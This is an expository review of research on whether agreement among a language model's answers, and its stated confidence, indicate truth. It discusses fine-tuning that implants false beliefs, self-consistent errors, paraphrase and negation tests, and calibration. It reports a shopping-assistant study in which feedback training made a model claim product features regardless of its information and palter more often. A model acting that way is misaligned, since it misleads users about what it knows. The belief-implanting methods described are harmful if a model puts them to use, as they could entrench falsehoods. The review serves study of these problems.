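Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that its purpose was to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed which parts were false. The notices made training less effective at implanting the least plausible claims but had little or no effect on the others, even though the model readily identified such documents as false when asked. The only training that failed to implant the claims consisted of conversations in which the model was instructed to pretend that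 they were true.

The apparent credibility of the sources didn't matter much either. Replacing invented experts and institutions with real ones, or removing them all, had no strong effect. This seems at odds with the experiments of Li and colleagues and Krasheninnikov and colleagues, where models learned more from sources that had proved reliable. But in Li and colleagues' experiment, documents from different sources contradicted each other during training. Here every document about the fact agreed, so there was less to gain from favoring some sources over others.

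This experiment is not a good model of how myths spread in pretraining, because the model was trained on tens of thousands of documents about one claim, all at the end of training. But it does show that false text can lead a model to give false answers, and that the main protection against this is conflict between the false claim and other things the model has learned.

### Supplying the fact in the prompt

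An ordinary prompt can also make a model go along with a false claim, but the effect is shallower. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, prompted models used the claim in tasks and indirect reasoning but often abandoned it when challenged.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to close this gap. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact placed in a marked slot in the prompt. Then they put a new false fact in the slot and asked the model about it. Their "belief rate" is the share of responses in which the model acts on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source in either its reasoning or its answer.

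The original model had a belief rate of 9% on simple questions, and when it went along with a fact, it almost always said where the fact came from. Training on 100 facts raised the rate to 65%, and training on 10,000 to 86%. The trained model was more likely than a model with an implanted fact to back down when a user challenged it twice. But Sutradhar and Roger found no more traces of words like "false" and "wrong" in the trained model's internal activations for false facts in the slot than for true ones. In the original model, false facts produced many more.

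They then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt. This raised the belief rate again on some tests. However, the reward was nearly the same as the measurement, and Sutradhar and Roger warn that such scores are harder to trust. The same concern applies to TruthfulQA if developers train models to score well on it.

### Could consistency tests expose a false fact?

Repeating or rewording the question probably wouldn't reveal that the answer is false. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on false facts using only English documents, and it was just as likely to affirm them in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. They also implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before it answers, and found no consistent decline in belief with up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. The model switched between the true and false answers partway through in at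 most 10% of cases. On a question about baking cakes, it mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still recommended 450°F, the implanted answer.

Questions about a fact's implications are more useful. After training on paraphrases of a single description, the model answered direct questions about as well as it did after training on varied documents, but it was much worse at applying the fact elsewhere. Another method, AlphaEdit, which directly changes the stored association between two concepts, often implanted one consequence of a fact without the rest. Tests of logical consistency could therefore expose a fact that a model can state but not apply, or one that conflicts with much else it has learned, like the false law of gravity.

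These measures would be less likely to expose a plausible falsehood that many varied documents support. Real misconceptions are often plausible. The belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, for example, contradicts very little else that people write, so a model could repeat it in any wording or language and give sensible advice about hand care that assumes it. The measures might also count against a surprising truth, because they detect poor fit with the rest of the training text.

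## What agreement among a model's answers adds

Agreement among a model's answers is evidence of truth only if true answers agree with each other more than false ones do. Agreement among repeated samples is the easiest kind to achieve. Agreement across paraphrases is harder, consistency between answers about a claim and its negation is harder still, and agreement with related facts is the hardest. A model that imitates a widespread falsehood can pass all these tests, but each one requires a different kind of support in the training text.

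### Repeated samples

A model that only imitates its training text can give the same answer every time even when the text contains conflicting answers. Suppose 80% of the texts that answer a question give the same false answer, and the rest give the true one. An imitator that reproduced these proportions would give the false answer 15 times in a row only 3.5% of the time. But researchers often sample at a low temperature, which favors tokens that are already probable. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the possible next tokens and rescales them to sum to 1. If the answers are single tokens, the false one's probability rises from 80% to 94%, and the chance of 15 false answers in a row rises to 40%. If 95% of the texts gave the false answer, that chance would be 96%.

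Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, used this temperature to study errors that a model repeats. They took the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable token, then drew 15 random samples. They counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning as that answer.

One study counted self-consistent errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer when asked the same question repeatedly. It tested nine post-trained Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. Larger models made far fewer errors of other kinds, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

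In an invented example, a small model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, 600 of them unanimously, and 60 of its 300 errors are also unanimous. A larger model gets 850 right, 800 of them unanimously, and 60 of its 150 errors are unanimous. Unanimous answers are slightly more reliable in the larger model (93% correct, compared with 91%), but a check for disagreement misses 40% of the larger model's errors, compared with 20% of the smaller model's.

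The number of self-consistent errors may stay stable because they come from common falsehoods, which a better imitator would still repeat. There are at least two other explanations. Post-training often makes models overconfident, so larger post-trained models might give less varied answers, whether right or wrong. The answer key might also contain mistakes, in which case better models would more consistently give correct answers that are marked wrong.

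Tan and colleagues then tested whether existing methods detect self-consistent errors. For each of four models, they built one test set in which all errors were self-consistent and another in which none were, with equal numbers of errors and of correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and two question sets.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
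| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Same-set probe combined with a probe on a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on errors selected for having no variation in meaning. It can do worse than chance because some correct answers vary in meaning. P(True) and the probes, however, did better than chance on every test, so the models carried some information about these errors that their samples didn't show. That information could be about whether the answer is true, or only about which questions tend to be hard.

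The second model in the last row is a verifier that reads the first model's answer. A separate probe scores the answer from the verifier's activations, and the final score is a weighted average of the two probes. This may help because the models make different errors, or because the verifier encodes more knowledge. Tests with different verifiers for Qwen2.5-7B suggest that both matter. A verifier of similar size from another family raised AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, slightly more than one from the same family (0.836). With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as verifier, AUROC reached 0.869, and the best weighting gave the original model's probe zero weight.

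### Whether models share their errors

If self-consistent errors came mostly from falsehoods that dominate the web, models trained on similar text should make the same errors. Tan and colleagues found little sign of this in the one pair of models for which they report a figure. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

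This counts against common falsehoods as the main cause of Qwen's repeated errors on these questions. It also counts against mistakes in the answer key, since two good models should often agree on the true answer that the key marks wrong. Errors specific to one model fit better with imperfect recall, where the model has retained a wrong association and no competing one.

The figure still doesn't show that shared falsehoods are unimportant. Llama is five times larger and probably answered many of the questions correctly. It might also have given Qwen's wrong answer in 14 of 15 samples, which wouldn't count. Neither TriviaQA nor SciQ focuses on misconceptions. Tan and colleagues suggest the cause could be misconceptions in the training data or biases from later supervised training, and they call for controlled experiments.

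Larger comparisons seem to point the other way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option an average of 60% of the time on the leaderboard with 71 models (33% by chance) and 42% of the time on the one with 349 models (13% by chance). More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

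These results are compatible with the 9.6%, because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Suppose a small model makes 100 repeated errors. A larger model answers 76 of those questions correctly and gives the small model's wrong answer to 10 of the other 24. The models then share a wrong answer on 10% of the questions the small model got wrong, but on 42% of the questions both got wrong. Multiple-choice questions also offer only a few wrong answers, and a question's wording may make one of them tempting.

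Answers can also agree because models prefer certain answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that this preference was the largest pattern in 24 models' errors apart from overall skill, but the pattern depended on one very small model. Letter preference therefore probably explains little of the agreement among capable models.

Shared errors, whatever their source, make a vote among models less useful. On a set of legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Asking a second model is therefore more likely to catch one model's failures of recall than a falsehood that both have learned.

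### Paraphrases

Paraphrase tests can catch an imitator that learned a falsehood as a fixed phrase, because its answer might change when the wording does. But people phrase popular myths in many ways, so a good imitator would repeat the false answer under most rewordings, as GPT-3 did on reworded TruthfulQA questions.

Large-scale testing of factual answers with paraphrases goes back to the ParaRel benchmark. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced it, with 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as the one between a television series and its first network. A model fills in the blank in "Homeland originally aired on ___" and then in "Homeland premiered on ___", choosing from a list of possible answers. Its consistency is the share of paraphrase pairs for which it gives the same answer.

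The consistency test covers only the 31 relations with a single correct answer. Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, for example, so a model that names Albania as its neighbor in one sentence and Bulgaria in another hasn't contradicted itself. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), which revised the benchmark, kept this restriction.

| | Accuracy | Consistency | Correct on every pattern |
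|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| Always the relation's most common answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |

BERT and RoBERTa are early models that fill in missing words, so their scores are of historical interest. The last row is more relevant because it shows an extreme case of imitation. A rule that ignores the subject and always gives the most common answer for the relation is perfectly consistent but wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

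Consistency was somewhat related to correctness in the real models. BERT-large gave matching answers to 65% of pairs of patterns when at least one pattern produced the correct answer, and to 48% when none did. The facts can't explain why the model repeated a wrong answer, so the 48% must have another source, such as a familiar name or a shared phrase.

A later experiment used questions with more than one correct answer, so being correct was not enough to make a model's answers agree. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI models number sequences that could continue in more than one way. For example, 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 under one rule on their list and with 15 under another. In separate conversations, they asked a model for the next number and for the rule. GPT-4's two answers were consistent 82% of the time,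 compared with 15% if it had chosen at random among valid answers. For the older text-davinci-003, the figures were 67% and 8.5%.

Both rules were equally correct, so the models' self-consistency must have come from a stable preference among correct answers. Text-davinci-003, the only model whose probabilities Bartsch and colleagues could inspect, usually also gave substantial probability to the alternative continuations. The same kind of preference could lead a model to consistently give one of two competing false answers.

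### How paraphrase tests can fail

Paraphrases often share the words that matter most. Every ParaRel sentence about *Homeland* contains the title, so a model that has merely associated the title with a network can complete all of them consistently, even if the association is wrong. Replacing the title with a description of the series would be a harder test, but the model might fail it because it didn't recognize the series.

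A rewording can also change the correct answer. "Where was she born?" and "Where does she come from?" have different answers if a person moved as a child, so a model that tracks the truth would look inconsistent. Elazar and colleagues aimed for what linguists call quasi-paraphrases, which need only be close enough in meaning for the purpose. They discarded incorrect paraphrases from an earlier, automatically built collection, then had graduate students check a sample of the rest. The students accepted 95.5% of the intended paraphrases and recognized 98.3% of the sentences that weren't paraphrases. Researchers who use a language model to generate rewordings need a similar check.

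Judging whether two answers agree causes errors too. Elazar and colleagues don't count a city and its country as contradictory birthplaces, but a test for exact matches would. A test that required each answer to entail the other would also treat them as different, because "Lyon" implies "France" but "France" doesn't imply "Lyon". A more lenient test might accept any answer that shares a name with the right one, and so treat a father and son as the same person. Bartsch and colleagues chose number sequences partly because it is clear when two numbers differ.

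A paraphrase test checks whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded. If the versions share much of their wording, a mistaken model can look more stable than it is. If the rewording changes the question's meaning, an accurate model can look less stable, because the correct answer may change too. Both flaws make the score weaker evidence of whether the model tracks truth or imitates its training text.

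### Negations and complements

A model that imitates its training text might give high probability to both a myth and its negation, because people assert the myth in some texts and deny it in others, and each statement could be plausible in its own context. The two probabilities would then sum to more than 1.

Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, tested this in simulations of public opinion. A language model plays the members of a network, each of whom sees their own previous probability for a claim and those of their neighbors and then states a new one. To make the complementary request, the researchers replaced the claim with its only alternative and every probability $p$ with $1-p$, leaving any evidence unchanged. If $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the model's answers to the two requests, the discrepancy is

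$$\delta = q_0 + q_1 - 1,$$

which should be 0.

The study tested three small models: Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. Qwen's paired answers summed to 1.18 on average across 2,304 situations from a running simulation, and to 1.19 across 48 real claims from fact-checking organizations. Some individual discrepancies were larger than this second average suggests, because sums above and below 1 partly cancel. On the real claims, the sums differed from 1 by an average of 0.33.

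Difficulty with negation can't fully explain the discrepancies. Imel and Qi also invented 24 small worlds with exactly two outcomes, both described positively, as in "the token is red" and "the token is blue". Discrepancies still appeared in all three models and were two to ten times larger than the effect of a paraphrase. Replacing the second description with an explicit negation of the first made them larger for Qwen and Llama but smaller for Gemma.

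Conflicting training texts can't be the cause either, because no text describes these invented tokens. A tendency to agree with whatever claim is in the prompt would explain the sums above 1. But when the researchers restored the original source text to the simulated situations, Qwen's average sum fell to 0.89, so this tendency can't be the full explanation. The test mainly shows that the numbers depend on how the question is put, which is a problem for treating them as degrees of belief.

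Passing the test would show less than failing it. Imel and Qi point out that a model that always answers 50% is perfectly consistent but uninformative. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every myth and 10% to every correction is also consistent, but its answers are misleading.

Their method of repairing inconsistency illustrates this. It averages the first answer with one minus the second, giving $(q_0 + 1 - q_1)/2$. If a model answers 70% for "red" and 48% for "blue", the repaired answers are 61% and 39%. The Brier score, averaged over the two wordings, improves by $\delta^2/4$, or 0.0081, whether the token is red or blue, so the gain requires no information about the token's color.

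### Related facts

A model's answers about a false claim and its negation may be consistent with each other but conflict with its other answers. An imitator could fail this broader consistency test on an isolated falsehood, such as a wrong date that doesn't fit a person's biography, but it would do better on a myth that comes with supporting details.

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) began with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when other speakers in the prompt agreed on that answer.

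They suspected that a fact is more robust when a model also knows the facts around it. To test this, they collected 2,000 facts that don't change over time, each with about eight related facts concerning prerequisites, implications or associated topics. Their neighbor-consistency score is

$$S = \hat{p}_0 \prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat{p}_i^{\,1/m},$$

where $\hat{p}_0$ is the share of samples that answer the main question correctly, and $\hat{p}_i$ is the same share for the $i$th of $m$ related questions. If a model always answers the main question and seven related questions correctly, but gets an eighth right only 10% of the time, its score is about 0.75.

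Xu and colleagues then selected the facts for which the model gave the same answer in every sample, and compared those with high and low scores. In one test, other speakers either gave a wrong answer or discussed true facts about the wrong person. The table shows how much accuracy fell after one instance of this interference.

| Model | Highest-scoring 35% of facts | Lowest-scoring 35% of facts |
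|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-30B with extended reasoning | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

The related questions provided information that repeated sampling did not, since every fact in the comparison had a perfect or nearly perfect sampling score. Asking the models to reconsider their answers generally reduced the losses, while asking them to reason step by step sometimes increased them. The gap between high- and low-scoring facts did not clearly narrow in larger versions of Qwen2.5.

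But the score can't detect a falsehood without an answer key, because $\hat{p}_0$ and every $\hat{p}_i$ count correct answers. A model that always gave the same false answer would score 0, however well its false supporting details fitted together. The experiment therefore compares well-supported true answers with poorly supported ones, rather than true systems of answers with false ones.

Xu and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen2.5-32B, to keep its answers stable. They taught it 100 facts that it had mostly got wrong, then trained it to give the same answers when related or irrelevant text was present. With such text present, its average accuracy was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. The second stage rewards the model for matching its own earlier answers, whether or not they are true. The researchers acknowledge that someone could use it to entrench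 false information.

### Stability among beliefs

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, developed a measure that doesn't require the belief to be true. It adapts the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's proposal that a belief should remain probable given anything else a person doesn't reject. The stability of a belief $P$ is the fraction of the model's other non-rejected claims $x$ for which

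$$\Pr(P \mid x) > t,$$

where $t$ is a threshold for belief. If a model accepts 1,001 claims about cities and $P$ stays above the threshold given 880 of the other 1,000, its stability is 0.88.

The researchers got these probabilities from a probe that uses the model's activations to classify statements as true, false or neither, rather than by asking the model. They applied the probe to single statements and to sentences of the form "Given $x$, $P$". Across 12 post-trained models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, beliefs about the locations of cities were generally the most stable. The median of the models' average scores was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines.

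A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in stability. Stability was also somewhat related to behavior. Dies and colleagues paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability, then challenged the model three times about each. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs moved more on average. The evidence for individual combinations was weak, with only 11 of the 36 confidence intervals for the difference entirely above zero and one entirely below.

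The same claims also tended to be unusually stable in different models, even after accounting for each model's strength of belief in them. This overlap could reflect the facts or shared training text, and Dies and colleagues note that it could also result from features of the statements or of the measurement.

A more basic problem with using stability as a sign of truth is that the measure leaves out every claim the model rejects. Suppose a model has learned a false history of a war, including false dates, causes and casualties, and rejects the true accounts. Its false beliefs would be tested only against claims that support them or are unrelated to them, so they could be highly stable. Dies and colleagues make a similar point about behavior when they note that a wrong judgment that resisted all counterevidence would be stable without being reliable. They present stability as a description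 of a model's beliefs, not as a score to maximize.

### Truth as invariance

In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) argues generally for looking at agreement across changed conditions. He says high probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth, because unlikely things happen every day and a lie that appears a million times in the training text becomes probable. He draws on Nozick's later book *Invariances*, which describes an objective fact as one that stays the same under all admissible transformations. In special relativity, for example, an object's length depends on the observer's motion, but the spacetime interval between two events doesn't.

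An example from statistics shows why this might help a learner. Suppose $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 = \text{noise}(e^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + \text{noise}(e^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise}(1),$$

where the number in parentheses is the variance of the noise and $e$ differs between environments. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ always multiplies it by 1. The best prediction from $X_2$ multiplies it by $e^2/(e^2+\tfrac{1}{2})$, which is 0.67 when $e=1$ and 0.89 when $e=2$. In both environments, $X_2$ gives the more accurate predictions. But only the relation between $X_1$ and $Y$ stays the same, and it is the one that describes how $Y$ comes about.

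For language models, Lopez-Paz proposes varying the context of a question. A model would suggest several perspectives, such as those of a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist on a set of symptoms. It would answer from each perspective, then extract what the answers have in common, or abstain if they share nothing. Unlike majority voting, which repeats the same question, this method changes the conditions under which the model answers. He offers it as a sketch and reports no experiment. He also acknowledges that there is only limited evidence that an earlier training method based on the same principle improves on ordinary training.

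The argument depends on which changes of context are admissible. If a committed flat-earther's perspective is included, the shape of the Earth won't be invariant, and excluding that perspective as unreliable would require already knowing something about the answer. The same problem arises in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, where Qwen's correct answers often changed under misleading context. A test that admitted such contexts would reject many truths. Lopez-Paz accepts that no one can fix in advance which changes to admit. On Nozick's account, scientists revise the admissible changes together with their theories.

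A coherent set of falsehoods is an even greater problem. The false facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted persisted across languages, tasks and arguments, and in experiments with artificial training data, models didn't reliably filter out a consistent false rule. If the answers from every perspective depend on the same false text, they will agree for the wrong reason. Lopez-Paz concedes that the contexts of a single model aren't independent sources, and that comparing them can reveal the effects of framing but not errors shared by the whole training corpus.

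He could reply that a false system fails somewhere if conditions vary widely enough. Newtonian mechanics, which he discusses, predicts well across a huge range of ordinary conditions but goes wrong at speeds close to that of light. This defense works better for laws than for isolated facts. A false birthday for an obscure person may have no consequences that anyone could check outside a birth record.

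When the corpus is wrong, Lopez-Paz suggests using other models, retrieving documents or running experiments. Other models may have learned the same falsehood, and a search may return the texts that spread it. An experiment or an original record can expose the falsehood because it doesn't depend on how often people have repeated the claim.

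## What poor calibration shows after post-training

Neither good nor poor calibration establishes whether a model tracks the truth. When calibration is poor, the confidence scores can be wrong for reasons unrelated to what the model knows. In the earlier example, adding ten points to all of Model B's confidences worsened its calibration but didn't affect its discrimination.

This matters most for post-trained models, because developers reward them for responses that people like as well as for accurate ones. A model has some information about a question, gives an answer, and may state its confidence in that answer. Training could change the answer and the stated confidence without changing the information.

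### Information and assertion

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared models' claims with the information the models had. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. They tested Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as shopping assistants, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In each of 3,600 scenarios, the user wanted a certain feature, such as 5G support. The assistant's private information indicated that the cheapest product had the feature, indicated that it did not, or left this unknown. Another language model classified the assistant's claims.

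The table gives the percentage of Llama 3 8B's replies that made each claim. The remaining replies expressed uncertainty.

| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature was present, before | After | Claimed it was absent, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5 | 97.8 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Unknown | 20.9 | 84.5 | 16.8 | 5.8 |
| Absent | 11.8 | 67.9 | 61.9 | 25.8 |

Liang and colleagues measured the association between information and claims with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the information fully determines the claim. For three kinds of information and three kinds of claim,

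$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of replies and $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts are from what one would expect if claims and information were unrelated. V fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

The assistant still used some of its information after the training, though. If the three kinds of scenario are equally common, the percentages imply that its claims that the feature was present were right 73% of the time before the training and 39% after. Its claims that the feature was absent became much rarer, but they were right 75% of the time before and 79% after. If the assistant had stopped using its information altogether, only a third of its claims of absence would have been right.

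Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model believed. They asked it multiple-choice questions and took the probability of the first token of its answer as its degree of belief. Their Bullshit Index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between this probability and the model's explicit claims. The index rose by 0.285 after training. The model asserted features more often, especially when it gave them a low probability. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training weakened the model's adherence to the truth more than its grasp of it.

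The index can't establish this by itself, because it compares claims with beliefs and doesn't check the beliefs against the product information. The belief measure is also another output of the same post-trained model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) provides some independent support, finding that the internal pattern separating true from false statements is similar in base and post-trained models.

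This experiment shows that rewarding a model for pleasing users can weaken the link between the information it has and what it claims. A low calibration score after such training could therefore have a cause other than ignorance or imitation of the training text. The experiment concerns facts given in the prompt, so it doesn't test whether a model would be right where common text is wrong.

Scoring individual statements can also miss some of the damage. The training made paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead, more frequent, and the estimated harm from each instance to users' purchasing decisions nearly doubled. Marking each statement true or false would count many of these replies as accurate.

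### Do stated numbers copy human habits?

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) had five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, answer questions and state their confidence. Most of the stated confidence levels were between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. People talk about confidence in much the same way, so the researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human speech.

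This kind of imitation differs from distributional mimicry. A model could copy how people express certainty without copying how often they give each answer. Its answers could be accurate even if its stated confidence only imitated the way people talk.

Xiong and colleagues compared two measures of GPT-3.5's confidence on GSM8K. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.548, hardly better than chance, while agreement among five sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.927. Its stated confidence reflected almost none of the information its sampled answers carried about which problems it could solve.

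The resemblance to human speech doesn't show where the numbers come from. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth searched the public training data of the OLMo models for the source (*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, 2026). For each question, they retrieved ten documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a confidence and the number stated. They estimated each document's influence by checking whether training on it would change the model in a similar direction to training on the model's own exchange.

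In OLMo2-13B, documents about the question's content were more influential in only about 44% of comparisons, which fits the imitation hypothesis, but in the two 7-billion-parameter models the figures were about 54% and 59%. Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns, but this comparison includes only one larger model.

Their method may also barely measure influence on the stated number itself. The results hardly changed when they left that number out of the calculation. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that the method mostly measures influence on the rest of the exchange. The method also misses relevant documents that use different words.

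Some evidence suggests that stated confidence is more than a manner of speaking. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two model families on 100 trivia questions. After they corrected errors in the benchmark, stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. But the models made only nine and eight errors, so a single error could change the AUROC by more than 0.1. Rewording the request without changing its meaning also moved stated confidence by 4 to 8 points on average, even though the answers stayed the same.

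### The same answer from a different speaker

If stated confidence measured only how likely an answer is to be correct, it shouldn't depend on who gave the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested this on six open models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They showed each model a question and a proposed answer, then asked for its confidence in that answer. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn.

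On MMLU, models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage, and 27 for confidence expressed in words such as "low" or "very high". For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. The wording of the percentage request also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer", but similar differences appeared with P(True) and on three other sets of questions.

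Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn than when it was presented as the user's. The facts are the same in both versions, so the extra confidence can't come from them. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had reason to give. Presenting the answer as the user's generally improved calibration without further training.

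Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the source of inflated confidence inside two post-trained models with 3 billion parameters. They took cases where a model was confident in a wrong answer but became much less confident when that answer was replaced with the correct one, and traced which parts of the network caused the change. Removing fewer than 1% of the connections eliminated about three-quarters of the model's preference for stating high numbers over low ones.

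Calibration improved greatly when the most important components were weakened at the moment the model stated its confidence. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama. But the intervention that gave Llama an ECE of 0.020 had a Brier score of 0.161, while a slightly weaker one had a worse ECE (0.063) and a better Brier score (0.146). The stronger intervention apparently also removed some useful differences in confidence between questions.

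Zhao and colleagues argue that these components raise confidence largely regardless of whether the answer is correct. In every case they chose, the model was less confident in the correct answer than in its own wrong answer, which may partly explain the result, although they also ran controls with other substituted answers. They suspect that post-training strengthens the effect but leave the comparison with base models to later work.

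### A small test of current models

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The models had to match the answers to a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man, and state their confidence in each match. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, so anyone who associates formal writing with age would probably match it to the wrong person.

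| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.015 |

(The accuracy and average confidence come from sessions without added context. The correlations also include three other versions of the matching task.)

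Stated confidence was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was correct. Calibration was also a poor guide to which model did best. Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate but underconfident by 27 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost equaled its accuracy, yet its confidence was no higher on correct matches than on wrong ones.

With only three texts, the correlations mostly show whether a model was more confident about the texts it tended to match correctly. One unusual text could produce a negative correlation. Lee presents the study as showing that this failure can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does. She has also lost the signed originals, so nobody can check the recorded ages, and she has no records of consent to research use. The results don't refute Saadat and Nemzer, who found that GPT-5.2's stated confidence was clearly higher on correct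 answers.

### Training a model to be calibrated

Lee thinks GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement over GPT-4o is consistent with deliberate training for calibration. Researchers have tried this for several years. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes an early attempt that fine-tuned GPT-3 to state probabilities such as "61%". *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) found that stated confidence was often too high despite such efforts.

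*ConfTuner* (2025) proposes training with a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being correct. The Brier score is a familiar example. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct and the model states $c$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $c = p$. For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, stating 60% costs 0.24 on average and stating 90% costs 0.33.

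This rewards a model for using whatever helps it predict its score, which need not be an ability to recognize true answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions on each of three topics and gets 90 right in geography, 60 in film and 30 in medicine. It could learn to state 90%, 60% or 30% confidence depending on the topic. It would then be perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.78, about the same as the average for semantic entropy in the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues. But it couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one within any topic.

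A calibration score that developers used as a training target is therefore weaker evidence of truth-tracking, at least on questions like those in the training, though it is still evidence that the model has learned something that predicts its own accuracy. If the model could also separate right answers from wrong ones within a topic, or on topics left out of training, a list of topic averages wouldn't explain its success. P(IK) only partly passed a test of this kind.

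The answer key matters even more when it supplies the reward. If the key contains a popular mistake, training will reward the model for being confident in that mistake and for doubting the correct answer.

Training can also make models overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work which found that reward models, the systems that score responses during post-training, often favor confident responses whether or not they are correct. Overconfidence that comes from such a reward doesn't show that the model lacks information. Developers of commercial models rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to know which rewards they used.

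### Which comparisons help

Comparing a base model's token probabilities and stated confidence with those of its post-trained version narrows the possible causes of a bad score. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this on MMLU. The table gives the ECE averaged over their six pairs of models.

| How the researchers measured confidence | Base model | Post-trained model in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
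| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated in words | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |

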